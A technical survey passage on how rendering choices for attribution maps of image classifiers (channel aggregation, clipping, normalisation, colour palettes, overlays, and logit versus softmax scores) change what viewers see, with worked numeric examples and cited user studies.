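Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, compared ways of reducing a pixel's red, green and blue attributions to one number. They worked with classifiers that detect disease and damage in photographs of barley grains. Two invented pixels show how much the choice matters:

| Attributions (red, green, blue) | Mean | Largest value | Largest absolute value | Root mean square |
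|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.5, −0.4) | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| (−0.6, −0.5, −0.4) | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.51 |

The pixel with mixed signs counts slightly against the class if we take the mean, and strongly for it if we take the largest value. The largest absolute value and the root mean square give the two pixels the same value because neither keeps the sign. A researcher who uses either one has already dropped the signs, perhaps unintentionally.

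The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. Averaging the mixed pixel's three values first gives 0.1, while taking their absolute values first gives 0.5, which makes the pixel five times as bright.

Adding the channels together preserves completeness, so the pixel totals still sum to the change in the model's output. Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues (2026) added the channels for this reason in *Expresso-AI*, where they applied DeepLIFT to a network that estimates the severity of depression from videos of faces.

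No way of combining the channels shows which colour mattered. This is a loss for pink fusarium, one of the grain diseases, because its main visible sign is a pink discolouration. Plotting the three channels separately would keep that information, but each map would then need three pictures.

### Keeping or dropping the signs

If a rendering shows absolute values, the −6 in the six-value example becomes 6 and looks like the second-strongest support for the class, although it is the strongest evidence against the class. If the rendering shows only positive values, the −6 looks the same as a pixel with no effect. Absolute values also break completeness, because the six attributions sum to 38 but their absolute values sum to 52.

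Whether the sign of a plain gradient is meaningful depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues contrast MNIST digits with ImageNet photographs. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient means adding white at that pixel would raise the class score. A positive gradient on a stroke of the digit is a signal for the class.

An object in a photograph can be lighter or darker than its background, so a network that recognises balls may have positive gradients for a white ball on a dark background and negative gradients for a dark ball on a bright one. The ball supports the prediction in both pictures, and the sign shows only whether making it brighter or darker would strengthen that prediction. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this may be why absolute values gave them clearer pictures on ImageNet.

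The argument doesn't necessarily apply to Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. Their signs show whether a pixel raised or lowered the output relative to the baseline, which viewers often want to know. Moreno and colleagues, for instance, use signed totals to identify which video frames pushed the prediction towards or away from depression. But their heatmaps show absolute values, so a viewer who sees a bright mouth can't tell whether the mouth raised or lowered the predicted severity.

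Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that negative attributions arise in two ways. Often they lie beside positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two sides of an edge get opposite signs. In a photograph of a fireboat, all the negative pixels were of this kind, and showing them mostly added clutter. But occasionally a whole feature is negative because it counts against the predicted class, and hiding its negative attributions would remove part of the explanation.

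Nobody can know in advance which case applies, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend showing experts both signs at first and suppressing the negative values only if they prove mostly redundant. This advice can't be applied to standard Grad-CAM, because its final ReLU removes the negative values before the map is rendered. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes the ReLU as part of the method.

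### Clipping extreme values

Suppose a renderer shows only positive values and gives the largest one full brightness. In the six-value example, the 40 gets 100 per cent and the 3 gets 3/40, or 7.5 per cent, which is almost black. If the renderer first clips the values at 6, the 40 becomes 6 and the 3 gets 3/6, or 50 per cent, so the viewer can now see it.

The fireboat photograph shows the same problem at full size. Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to explain the prediction of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Without clipping, the map highlighted water jets on the left but not the jets on the right or the structure of the boat. It looked much like a map of only the 500 strongest pixels, which held 7.7 per cent of the total attribution.

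They then found that to have 75 per cent of the positive attribution in view, a viewer would need to see pixels with as little as about 1/25 of the strongest pixel's attribution. On a display with brightness levels from 0 to 255, the weakest of these pixels would be at about 10, which people can't distinguish from black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio between the strongest and weakest of these pixels from 25 to 5 and raised the weakest to about 50, which is visible.

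The long tail appeared across 63 images with Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation. For all three methods, it took roughly the strongest 150,000 of about a million pixels to cover 80 per cent of the attribution. Smilkov and colleagues also found that gradient maps could come out almost entirely black without clipping, and that clipping at the 99th percentile was sufficient.

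Clipping hides differences at the top of the range. After clipping at 6, a pixel with an attribution of 6 would look the same as the one with 40. Clipping also makes the weak pixels seem more important as a group. In the example, the pixels with attributions of 2 and 3 have 11 per cent of the positive attribution, but 45 per cent of the brightness after clipping.

Clipping can mislead more seriously when the map shows absolute values. The −6 becomes 6 and gets full brightness, like the 40, so the strongest evidence against the class looks identical to support almost seven times as large.

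A phrase like "we removed the top 2 per cent" can also refer to different rules. The 99th percentile is based on a count of pixels, so about 10,500 pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 map are above the limit. Moreno and colleagues use a cumulative sum and leave 2 per cent outside the range. If that means 2 per cent of the total attribution, the rule would clip at most about 130 pixels of the fireboat map, because the strongest 500 pixels hold 7.7 per cent of the total. It would clip nothing in the six-value example, because the value 40 alone makes up 77 per cent of the absolute total.

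### Doctors' views on clipping

More coverage doesn't always help the viewer. Sundararajan and colleagues asked five board-certified ophthalmologists to assess retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. After each assessment, the doctors saw two renderings of the same Integrated Gradients map side by side and chose the one that better supported their assessment. Each image went to two of the five doctors, who judged it independently, and the renderings were placed left or right at random.

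The doctors compared two renderings on 87 images, one unclipped and one that capped values above the 95th percentile and set values below the 30th to zero. They preferred the unclipped rendering by about two to one. They reported that the unclipped rendering missed important features more often, while the clipped one more often highlighted irrelevant features. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that their clipping had been too aggressive and suggested a slider that lets viewers adjust it.

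The retinal image printed in the paper illustrates well what clipping can reveal, but a reader who saw only that example would guess the overall result wrongly. Both doctors who judged it preferred the clipped rendering, because the unclipped one missed or barely showed the most important signs of disease.

The doctors' preference also doesn't measure faithfulness. In the printed example, the clipped map highlighted a notch in the image that has nothing to do with the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that some makes of camera supplied many cases of a certain type, so the network may have learned to use the notch as a clue. A doctor could reasonably call the notch irrelevant and prefer the rendering without it, but someone checking the network for faults would need to see it.

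### Normalising and the neutral colour

Normalising fits the values to the range of the colour scale. Researchers can scale each map by its own extremes or use one scale for a whole set, as Tětková and colleagues did. With signed values, they also have to decide where zero falls on the colour scale.

A diverging palette has one colour for each end and a neutral colour, often white, in the middle. Viewers read the neutral colour as "no effect". Min–max scaling assigns the smallest value to one end of the palette and the largest to the other, so the neutral colour falls halfway between them, even if that isn't zero. For the six values, the midpoint is (−6 + 40)/2 = 17. Every pixel below 17 gets the negative colour, including those with values of 0, 2 and 3.

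The table shows how strong the colour is for each value under four renderings. In the last column, 100 per cent means the full colour at that end of the palette.

| Value | Positive only | Positive only, clipped at 6 | Absolute values, clipped at 6 | Min–max scaling, diverging palette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% negative |
| −1 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 78% negative |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% negative |
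| 2 | 5% | 33% | 33% | 65% negative |
| 3 | 7.5% | 50% | 50% | 61% negative |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% positive |

A symmetric range, such as −40 to 40, makes zero white again, but the −6 then gets only 15 per cent of the full negative colour and may be hard to see. Murphy and Shrestha use a range from −b to b in one figure and never let b fall below 0.10. This lower limit prevents the scale from stretching very small attributions to full colour.

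Sundararajan and colleagues scale positive and negative values separately. This also keeps zero neutral and makes the −6 easy to see. However, the −6 and the 40 then both get the full colour of their hues, so a viewer might think the evidence for and against the class was evenly balanced.

Misplaced zeros can also affect SmoothGrad's difference maps, which subtract one class's rescaled map from another's. If the maps still contain negative values when they are rescaled from 0 to 1, zero may become a different value in each. It becomes 0.13 in a map that ranges from −6 to 40 and 0.5 in one that ranges from −1 to 1. A pixel that has no effect on either class would then get a difference of −0.37 and appear clearly blue. Taking absolute values before rescaling avoids this as long as each map has some pixels at zero.

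### Which colour means support

Researchers have no standard colour for support. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) draw positive values in blue and negative values in red in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, while Murphy and Shrestha do the reverse.

| Maps | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smilkov and colleagues, difference maps | First class dominates | Second class dominates | |
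| Murphy and Shrestha | For the class | Against the class | |
| Singh and colleagues | Against the class | For the class | |
| Tětková and colleagues | Against the class | | For the class |
| Sundararajan and colleagues | Against the class | | For the class |

A reader who applies one paper's colour convention to another paper's map may read the explanation backwards. If a map for the classifier that confused huskies with wolves showed the snow in red, the snow would be evidence for "wolf" under one convention and against it under another.

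A pixel in a SmoothGrad difference map is blue when its rescaled value is lower for the first class than for the second, so blue isn't necessarily evidence against a class. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.3 for the first class and 0.8 for the second is blue, although it may support both.

In their user study, Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students to compare explanations of different models, and opened the survey instructions with the meanings of blue, white and red. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labelling every picture with the class it explains, the prediction score and, if the picture distinguishes positive from negative attributions, the colour used for each.

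### Rainbow palettes and colour-vision deficiency

Many attribution maps use a rainbow palette, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that rainbow palettes are controversial but uses one because it is the norm for saliency maps. This makes some sense, since readers who know the convention will look for the red areas.

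A rainbow colour map has no obvious order from low to high. Its brightness rises and falls along the scale, and yellow, in the upper middle, is brighter than red at the top. Some steps between hues also stand out more than others, so a smooth slope in the data can look like a set of bands, and a viewer may mistake the edge of a band for the edge of a highlighted region.

The experimental evidence on rainbow palettes is mixed. Medical experts looking for signs of heart disease in coloured diagrams of arteries made fewer diagnostic mistakes with a perceptually ordered palette than with a rainbow. In other experiments, people drew better inferences from data shown in colourful palettes, including rainbows, and the researchers found no sign that the colour bands made participants see false features. None of these experiments used attribution maps, so they don't show how much a rainbow affects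 the choice between attribution methods.

Scientific American's *End of the Rainbow?* reports on a palette designed to be easier for colour-blind people to read than the rainbow. Red–green palettes are an especially poor choice for signed maps, because the most common forms of colour blindness make red and green hard to tell apart. A reader with one of these forms might think the −6 and the 40 in a red–green rendering have the same sign.

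Choosing an accessible palette may not be enough, however. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 455 people attribution maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and LIME in three palettes. These were BWR and Coolwarm, two diverging palettes that run from blue to red, and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour-vision deficiency.

Participants with and without visual impairments performed about equally well, but those with impairments were less confident. The cividis colour map did not eliminate the differences in how the two groups experienced the task, and sometimes increased them.

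The similar performance is weak evidence that the palette doesn't matter. Average accuracy was 51.4 per cent, and the other scores in the study imply that about half the correct answers were positive, so guessing would have given roughly 50 per cent. When nearly everyone is close to guessing, any benefit from a better palette is hard to detect. Cividis also differs from BWR and Coolwarm in both accessibility and colour structure. It runs from dark blue to yellow without a neutral middle, which makes zero harder to find in a signed map.

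### Smoothing and outlining

Smoothing removes scattered dots and joins nearby ones, so the highlighted area looks more like an object. Sundararajan and colleagues use two standard image-processing operations. Closing fills small holes in a highlighted region, and opening removes small isolated spots. After both operations, maps for photographs of a baboon and an African hunting dog were much less cluttered.

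As with SmoothGrad, the clutter may be real evidence, such as a noise-like texture the network relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore treat smoothing as a separate control, so a viewer can reduce it without changing the clipping.

They also turn maps into outlines, as follows:

1. Set every non-zero attribution to 1, which gives a mask of highlighted pixels.
2. Divide the mask into connected regions.
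3. Rank the regions by the total attribution inside them and keep the highest-ranked ones.
4. Draw only the border of each region that remains.

An outline leaves the photograph visible but hides differences inside the border. If the pixels with values of 2, 3 and 40 are neighbours, they share one outline and look equally important. The number of regions to keep is another choice that the viewer can't see from the picture.

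The ophthalmologists compared outlines with the clipped rendering on 51 images and preferred the outlines by about two to one. In the 36 judgements that went against the outline, they cited missed features 31 times. Sundararajan and colleagues think the smoothing may have removed small features before the outlines were drawn. This is a serious drawback in diabetic retinopathy, because some of the signs are tiny dark spots.

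The doctors did not compare outlines with the unclipped rendering because their time was limited. Both options beat the clipped rendering by similar margins, so the study doesn't show which is better. It also measured only the doctors' preferences, not whether the pictures improved their diagnoses. The error bars treat every judgement as independent, but all of them came from the same five people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

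### Laying the map over the photograph

Laying a coloured map over the image is the most common way to show which regions matter, according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025). An overlay makes it easy to see which object a highlight falls on, but it can also hide the details a viewer wants to check. The photograph's own colours can also mix with those of the map, so a faint red highlight that stands out on snow may be invisible on a red car.

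Sundararajan and colleagues avoid mixing the map's colours with the photograph's by turning the photograph grey before adding the map. This makes the highlights easier to read but removes the original colours, so they suggest letting viewers switch between the overlay and the untouched photograph.

Some researchers use the map as a mask instead, multiplying the photograph by it so that unimportant areas turn black. This brings back the problem with multiplying by the input, even if the attribution method avoided it. A dark pixel with a brightness of 0.1 and a mask value of 1 appears at 0.1, while a bright pixel with a brightness of 0.9 and a mask value of 0.2 appears at 0.18, so the less important pixel looks brighter.

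### A complete pipeline from 2026

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) use most of these steps in one procedure in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They study how groups of units inside an image classifier act together, and map the parts of a photograph that affect the output through those units. To render a map, they keep only positive values, average the colour channels and apply a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. They then rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, multiply it by 7, clip it at 1 and use it as a mask on the photograph.

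Multiplying by 7 before clipping gives full brightness to every pixel above one seventh of the maximum. Without the median filter, the 3 in the six-value example would get 52.5 per cent brightness, about the same as with clipping at 6.

The median filter can change a weak pixel's brightness considerably, depending on whether a strong pixel elsewhere has strong neighbours. If the 40 is an isolated pixel between the 2 and the 3, the filter replaces it with 3. The maximum falls from 40 to 3, and any pixel above 0.43, including the 2, gets full brightness. If the 40 belongs to a patch of similar values, its filtered value stays close to 40 and the 2 stays fairly dark.

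These choices suit a picture meant to show where a group of units acts, but they are less suitable for judging how strongly different regions contribute. Dropping the negative values may also lose more information in some parts of the network than in others. Melander and colleagues found that the sizes of a channel's positive and negative contributions were highly correlated in ResNet-50's early layers, but less so in later ones. A map of positive contributions therefore probably reveals less about the negative ones in later layers.

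### Nine renderings of the same map

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) measured how rendering affects viewers' judgements. The study used Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, and 90 participants each completed 60 trials. In each trial, participants saw one photograph with its object outlined and nine renderings of the same map, and were asked to select every rendering that faithfully captured the object, or none.

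Each participant saw only one type of rendering, with 30 people per type:

- A mask showed the regions above a threshold, without any difference in strength inside them.
- Contours drew five lines, each joining points of equal attribution.
- A heatmap gave every attribution its own colour, from dark red for low values to bright yellow for high ones.

The nine renderings differed in their settings, such as the threshold of the mask or the values at which the heatmap's colours began and ended. Zhao and colleagues also grouped the maps by how they fitted the object. Some overshot it, covering most of the object but also much of the background. Others undershot it, with most of the highlights inside the object but much of the object uncovered. The rest partially overlapped it. Each participant saw 20 maps from each group.

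On average, participants approved 3.59 of the nine renderings when the map included extra background and 2.41 when it missed parts of the object. In a side-by-side comparison, this preference would favour methods with broad, blurry highlights over methods that mark a few details, even if the network relies on those details.

For maps that overshot, the averages were 4.24 for contours, 3.90 for heatmaps and 2.63 for masks. Contours and heatmaps let viewers discount weakly highlighted background, while a mask shows the background as strongly as the object. When the overlap between map and object (shared area divided by the area covered by either) rose by 0.1, approvals rose by about 0.85 for contours and 0.80 for heatmaps, but only 0.44 for masks. This effect did not differ significantly between contours and heatmaps, and participants found contours more mentally demanding.

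Participants preferred higher thresholds for masks and contours when the highlighted area extended beyond the object, because a higher threshold shrinks that area. They preferred lower thresholds when the highlighted area covered too little of the object. Applying one threshold to every method may therefore favour methods whose maps suit that threshold, but choosing a separate threshold for each method lets researchers fit each map to the object.

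For heatmaps, the value at which the colour scale starts affected approval most. Raising it turns weak attributions dark and makes the background look clean. Removing small values similarly made maps look more focused in the RectGrad comparison.

Zhao and colleagues chose maps with an imperfect fit, since they expected rendering to matter little when a map clearly matched or clearly missed the object. They also spread the nine settings across the whole range, including extremes that few researchers would print. The averages of 3.59 and 2.41 therefore aren't approval rates for ordinary published maps. But even for maps that overshot, participants typically rejected more than half of the renderings they saw while accepting others made from the same numbers.

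## How the model's confidence changes a map

A network's confidence is the probability it gives to a class, and a confident prediction can still be wrong. Two attribution maps can look identical even if the network is 91 per cent confident in one prediction and 10 per cent confident in the other, because per-map normalisation rescales each map by its own extreme values before colouring it. Some methods also produce smaller attributions as confidence rises, so the most confident predictions can have the faintest maps.

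### Per-map normalisation and shared scales

Suppose we use Integrated Gradients to explain the class "dog" for two photographs. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 for the black baseline image, 0.91 for the first photograph and 0.10 for the second. With 1,000 classes, 0.10 can still be the highest probability. By completeness, the attributions sum to 0.90 for the first photograph and 0.09 for the second. The table divides both photographs into the same four regions and shows how bright each region looks.

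| Region | Attribution, firm prediction | Attribution, weak prediction | Brightness of both, per-map normalisation | Brightness of firm prediction, shared scale | Brightness of weak prediction, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.60 | 0.06 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Body | 0.20 | 0.02 | 33% | 33% | 3% |
| Grass | 0.10 | 0.01 | 17% | 17% | 2% |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Normalising each map separately makes the two maps look identical, so the weak prediction looks as well supported as the confident one. A shared scale keeps the tenfold difference but leaves the weak map almost blank, because the dog's body gets about 8 of 255 brightness levels, too few to see.

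Tětková and colleagues argue that a method's attribution values should be comparable across images, and that scaling each map separately makes maps seem equally important even when their magnitudes differ drastically. They therefore divide every map by the same number, the 99th percentile across the whole set, which limits the effect of outliers.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* also calls for a fixed range when people compare maps across many images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which studies what individual features of a network respond to, builds such a range from two percentiles, $P_1$ and $P_2$, of all the attributions in a set of maps. An attribution $u$ gets the brightness

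$$\frac{u - P_1}{P_2 - P_1}$$

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. A map whose values all lie below $P_1$ comes out completely blank. This means only that its attributions are small compared with the rest of the set, so the choice of the other images affects what the viewer sees.

Normalising each map separately can add highlighting even when the image doesn't contain what the map is meant to locate. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested this with maps of where a concept, such as a visible tag added to a photograph, appears in an image. For each tag, it used 200 test images with the tag and 200 images of the same class without it. On the images without the tag, scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum produced substantially more highlighting than using fixed bounds estimated from example images. These maps show concepts rather than class predictions, but min–max scaling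 works the same way on both, stretching even slight variation to the full range of colours.

Even on a shared scale, brightness doesn't measure confidence, because positive and negative attributions can cancel. A total of 0.09 might come from 0.60 for the dog's face and −0.51 for a collar that suggests another class. That map would be bright because it shows strong evidence both for and against the class, although the prediction is weak.

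A shared scale also doesn't help much when the maps come from different methods. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) describes three methods whose values have different ranges. RISE, which covers images with random masks, produces probability differences between 0 and 1. PolyCAM multiplies activations and can produce any positive number, while SmoothGrad's values are usually close to zero. The paper reports that when maps were averaged without normalisation, PolyCAM dominated the result. In a side-by-side figure with one scale, PolyCAM's column would be bright and SmoothGrad's nearly blank, whatever the quality of the maps.

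### The softmax effect

Confidence can also change the attributions before anyone draws them. Take a network with two classes, whose logits are $S_1$ and $S_2$. Softmax gives the first class the probability

$$p = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = S_1 - S_2$$

so the probability depends only on the first class's lead, $d$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the lead is

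$$\frac{dp}{dd} = \frac{e^{-d}}{(1 + e^{-d})^2} = p(1-p)$$

because $1 - p$ equals $e^{-d}/(1 + e^{-d})$. The chain rule then gives the gradient for pixel $i$:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial S_1}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial S_2}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The bracket shows how strongly the pixel affects one class's lead over the other. The factor in front depends only on the confidence. The table gives this factor and the corresponding one for the log probability, which Lerma and Lucas propose as a third option in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023).

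| Probability $p$ | Factor for the probability, $p(1-p)$ | Factor for its logarithm, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.001 |

If the logits respond to the pixels in the same way, the gradient map at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 250 times fainter than at 50 per cent. The pixels still matter, but the probability is nearly flat close to its maximum, like the one-variable function that motivated Integrated Gradients. The map is also faint for a class with a probability of 0.01. Using the gradient of the log probability fixes the problem for improbable classes but not for nearly certain ones.

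On a shared scale, gradient maps tend to fade as the model's confidence grows, while the total attribution in an Integrated Gradients map rises. If Integrated Gradients explains the probability and the baseline's probability is 0.01, completeness makes the total rise from 0.49 to 0.989 as the prediction goes from 50 to 99.9 per cent. A viewer who reads faint colours as weak evidence will misread the gradient maps.

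Per-map normalisation removes the factor $p(1-p)$ from a plain gradient map, because the factor is the same for every pixel. It can't remove it from an Integrated Gradients map, because the factor varies along the line from the baseline to the image. The parts of the line where the probability is changing contribute most, so the choice between logit and probability can alter the map's pattern as well as its brightness.

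With more than two classes, the pattern can change even for gradient-based methods. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that a Grad-CAM map for the probability of class $c$ combines the maps for all the logits, before the final ReLU:

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}}\right)$$

Here $E_c^{\text{pre}}$ is the map for the class's own logit, and $E_k^{\text{pre}}$ is the map for a rival's. The weights $p_c p_k$ add up to $p_c(1 - p_c)$, so the overall factor is the same as before. Each rival counts in proportion to its probability. If the class has a probability of 0.7 and its two rivals have 0.2 and 0.1, the differences from those rivals get weights of 0.14 and 0.07.

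### Grad-CAM maps that come out blank

Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, measured how often high confidence leads to a dark map. They used VGG-19, an ImageNet network, and 12,525 photographs that it classified correctly. They computed Grad-CAM maps from the probabilities and normalised each map with the formula

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min} + \varepsilon}$$

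where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Without it, per-map normalisation would stretch even the faintest non-zero map to full brightness. With it, the brightest pixel reaches only half of full brightness when the map's range equals $\varepsilon$, and less when the range is smaller. Lucas and colleagues called such maps "dark" and counted them for several values of $\varepsilon$.

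The dark Grad-CAM maps came from images for which the network's output was close to 1. For a photograph of guitar picks, the network's confidence rounded to 100 per cent and the map was too faint to see. The maps for a soccer ball, classified with 85.6 per cent confidence, were visible.

The term $\varepsilon$ makes this kind of failure especially misleading. It was $10^{-8}$ in the main test, so a map with a range of $10^{-6}$ reaches 99 per cent of full brightness, while a map with a range of $10^{-9}$ reaches only 9 per cent. Maps for nearly all predictions therefore look equally strong, but those for the most confident predictions are so dark that the network seems to have found nothing. In the two-class formula, if the map of the logit difference had a range of 1, the probability map would be dark only if the confidence exceeded 99.999999 per cent.

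Lucas and colleagues introduced RSI-Grad-CAM to avoid this problem. It replaces the gradient at the photograph with gradients accumulated between a black image and the photograph, much as Integrated Gradients does. Their figures show visible maps from RSI-Grad-CAM beside faint ones from Grad-CAM, but the contrast depends partly on their having run Grad-CAM on softmax probabilities. Selvaraju and colleagues defined Grad-CAM with logits, and Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that removing the softmax layer avoids the effects of a saturated output. A blank Grad-CAM column in such a figure may therefore be evidence against using probabilities rather than against Grad-CAM itself.

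The count is direct evidence of a link between confidence and brightness, but it covers only one network at the extreme end of the confidence range. It doesn't show how maps change between 60 and 90 per cent confidence, or whether they change for misclassified images. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) changes a model's confidence through calibration, which adjusts its probabilities so that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. The paper compares maps from before and after calibration using structural similarity, and also tests their faithfulness, visual coherence and stability. This design isolates confidence better than comparing different photographs, because the image stays the same.

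### What logits avoid and what they lose

Using logits removes the factor $p(1-p)$, so the gradient no longer vanishes just because the softmax is saturated. But it also removes the comparison between classes. Logits of 10 and 9.9 give the first class a probability of only 0.52, while logits of 3 and −3 give it 0.998. If the baseline's logits are zero, Integrated Gradients gives the first class a total attribution of 10 in the uncertain case and 3 in the nearly certain one. So even on a shared scale, a stronger logit map doesn't necessarily mean the model is more confident.

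Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, exploited this gap with an altered copy of VGG-19. They added the same quantity to every logit:

$$t = 10 \sum_k A^k_{00}$$

where $A^k_{00}$ is the activation in the top left corner of the $k$-th feature map in the last pooling layer. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original for every image. Yet the Grad-CAM maps computed from its logits highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities didn't change.

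The logit maps correctly show that the logits of the altered network depend on the corner. They are wrong only as explanations of why the network chose one class over another. For the classifier that relied on snow, by contrast, a map highlighting the background would reveal a real fault.

Lerma and Lucas suggest someone could use such a change to undermine trust in a model. They also think something similar could arise by accident, because training doesn't push the network to remove a term that doesn't affect its probabilities. Their example shows that a network can have this problem, but not how often ordinary training produces it. A simple remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, or between one logit and the average of all of them, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with the weights. If a corner pixel's gradients are 0.2 and 0.1 for two classes and the added term raises them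 to 10.2 and 10.1, the difference is still 0.1.

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) makes a related objection to class activation mapping (CAM), the method that Grad-CAM generalises. CAM works on networks that compute each logit by averaging a grid of scores over the image, and it uses that grid as the map. Adding the same constant to every cell of every class's grid leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the map, because one common way to draw it sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum.

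| Grid | Values | Divided by the maximum | Min–max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1, 0, 1, 4 | 0, 0, 0.25, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 1 |
| Plus 6 | 5, 6, 7, 10 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 1 |
| Minus 3 | −4, −3, −2, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 1 |

So the same predictions can come with a map that covers the whole image or one that marks a single spot. Min–max scaling removes this difference, as Kim, Choe and colleagues point out, but it always gives the lowest cell a value of zero, even if the network depends on that part of the image. It also wouldn't help with Lerma and Lucas's network, where the added term is in one corner rather than spread evenly.

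### Halving the logits

Dividing all the logits by 2 keeps their order, so the network predicts the same class for every image and only its confidence changes. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate an overconfident network, divides the logits by a number chosen to make the probabilities more accurate.

Suppose the first of two classes has a probability of 0.99, so its logit is about 4.6 higher than the other's. Halving the logits reduces this lead to 2.3 and the probability to about 0.91. The gradient of the logit halves at every pixel, but the gradient of the probability becomes about four times as large, because the factor $p(1-p)$ rises about eightfold, from 0.0099 to 0.083.

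On a shared scale, the change would therefore make the logit map half as bright and the probability map about four times as bright. Normalising each map separately would hide both changes. So a difference in brightness between two networks' maps may reflect the size of their logits rather than the features they use.

With three or more classes, the probability map may also change its pattern. For logits of 4, 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.87, and the second class has 88 per cent of the remainder. Halving the logits lowers the first class's probability to 0.67 and the second class's share of the remainder to 73 per cent, so the third class's map has more influence on the result. The normalised logit map stays the same.

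*CAMERAS* (2021), which introduces a high-resolution relative of Grad-CAM, concludes from example maps of several models that similar attention to fine details causes similar confidence. Similar maps and similar confidence may well occur together, but the halved network counts against the causal claim because it has the same normalised logit map as the original and a different confidence. Testing the claim would require changing which features a model uses while keeping the scale of its logits fixed.

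### Subtracting maps for two classes

The scale of each map also matters in SmoothGrad's class-difference figure, which rescales two classes' maps before subtracting one from the other. Suppose the "monkey" map is 10 on the monkey and 0 on the spoon, and the "spoon" map is 0 on the monkey and 0.1 on the spoon.

If we scale each map to a maximum of 1 before subtracting, the difference is 1 on the monkey and −1 on the spoon. The monkey appears in full red and the spoon in full blue, as though the network had equally strong evidence for both. If we subtract the original values, the difference is 10 on the monkey and −0.1 on the spoon. On a colour scale from −10 to 10, the spoon appears at 1 per cent of full blue, which is too faint to see.

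Scaling can also hide a real difference between maps. If the map for "monkey" has values of 10 and 5 in two regions and the map for "spoon" has 0.1 and 0.05 in the same regions, both become 1 and 0.5 after scaling. Their difference is zero everywhere, so the figure is blank, although the first map was a hundred times as strong.

With signed gradients, subtracting the logit maps before scaling gives the bracketed term in the two-class softmax formula, so normalising the difference produces the same picture as normalising the gradient of the probability. Scaling the two maps separately loses this equivalence. The resulting figure can still show where each class's evidence is strongest, but not which class has more.

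Kim, Choe and colleagues tested how well each method's class-difference maps locate the body parts that distinguish two bird species. They measured average precision, which is higher when pixels on those parts rank above all others. Across 191 pairs of species that differ in up to three body parts, their own method, CALM, scored 34.3 per cent, CAM 29.6, SmoothGrad 16.5 and the plain gradient 13.9.

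The difference in scale may account for part of CALM's lead. Its values are probabilities that add up to the probability of the class, so subtracting one map from another has a clear meaning. The older methods' maps were normalised separately before subtraction. The score also pools pixels from several images under one threshold, so stretching a faint map to full range can rank its irrelevant pixels above relevant ones from another image. CALM also requires changes to the last layers of the network, so its maps don't explain quite the same model as the others.

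### Conflicting advice on logits and probabilities

Researchers disagree about which output suits which method. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* generally favours probabilities, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found nearly the reverse. They trained networks to change their prediction when a trigger pattern appeared in the image, then tested whether attribution methods could find the trigger. Grad-CAM and a related method did better with probabilities, while Integrated Gradients and related methods did better with logits. Results for plain gradients and SmoothGrad varied.

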